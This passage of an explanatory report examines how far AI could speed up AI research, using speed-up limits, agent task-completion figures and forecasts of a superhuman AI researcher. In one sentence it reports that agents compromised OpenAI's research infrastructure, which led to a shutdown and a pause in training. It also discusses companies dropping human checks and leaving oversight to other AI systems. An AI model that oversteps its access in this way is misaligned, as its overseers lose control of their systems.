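| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

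If 5% of the work stays human, research cannot go on without people, yet a year's progress could take as little as 18 days. AI research could therefore need people and still move much too fast for institutions to follow. But as long as the human share, s, stays fixed, the speed-up has a ceiling, which is enough on its own to prevent progress from accelerating without end.

The formula works the same way for anything else that keeps its old speed, such as waiting for a training run to finish. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks, and computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. The British letter adds a shortage of new training data and AI's inability to interpret ambiguous results by itself. A defender of the singularity claim could reply that better researchers get more out of each experiment, so automated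 ones might need less computing power for the same progress. OpenAI's records can't settle this, because although its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than ever before, the company's computing power had grown too.

METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. By the formula, at most 59% of the work can still be going at its old speed. The human share could be much smaller if AI is slower at its part, so this upper limit is little help in estimating how far the speed-up could go.

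### How the human share could shrink

The limit of 1/s applies only while s stays the same, and s can fall as AI takes over more tasks. In a later update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the share of research tasks agents completed by themselves rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

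Although these figures come from a company measuring its own products, they show that agents working alone still failed about two times in three on the longer tasks. In the six months covered by the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also set OpenAI's research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided when to scale up or deploy a system. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

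A task can stop needing a person quite suddenly. When an AI meets 65% of the requirements, it saves some time, but someone still has to find and fix its mistakes. Once its output is reliably acceptable, nobody needs to check it. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI has now partly automated that step.

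People can also get faster at the work they keep. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. If AI doubled the speed at which people did the last 5% of the work, the limit on the total speed-up would rise from 20 times to 40. The study was a pilot on a single task with a measurable goal, so the effect on judgement about what to research may be much smaller.

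Finally, a company can drop a human step, which becomes more tempting as AI gets faster. If people did 5% of the work and AI did the rest 100 times as fast, people would account for 84% of a project's time. Removing the human steps would make research about six times as fast, even if those steps were there to catch dangerous mistakes. The heads of the UK AI Security Institute warn that AI could produce more code and experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and errors that those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

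Anthropic's figures in the same letter show how quickly the balance can change. Claude did most of the work in less than 1% of the company's research tasks in February 2026 and, under human supervision, in 26% by August. However, the company had not yet seen a fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

Companies can also choose to slow down. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, but work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power this freed. A pause limited to one model may therefore slow research less than it seems.

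### Forecasts

Forecasters disagree about whether and when AI research will stop needing people. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

These forecasts have moved a great deal. In April, the group's Daniel Kokotajlo brought forward his median date for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, then gave only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The November revision followed METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic. That estimate has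 a wide range and depends partly on a guess about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If progress were 1.3 times the old pace, the low end of the range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same week about how soon superintelligence will arrive. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so his forecast depends on how well AI's success in work that proof checkers can verify carries over to research that they can't.

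Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Even the most sceptical of these forecasts leaves a substantial chance of very fast change within a few years. But confident early predictions about dates have often been wrong, including Good's that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century.

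The AI Futures Project's milestone also compares AI with people alone. A company reaches it when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Even then, the company could get better research from AI and people together. OpenAI's target for March 2028 is an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Kirgis and colleagues' method could test whether that supervision improves the research, if one agent worked on an unpublished question alone and another worked on it with a researcher's help.
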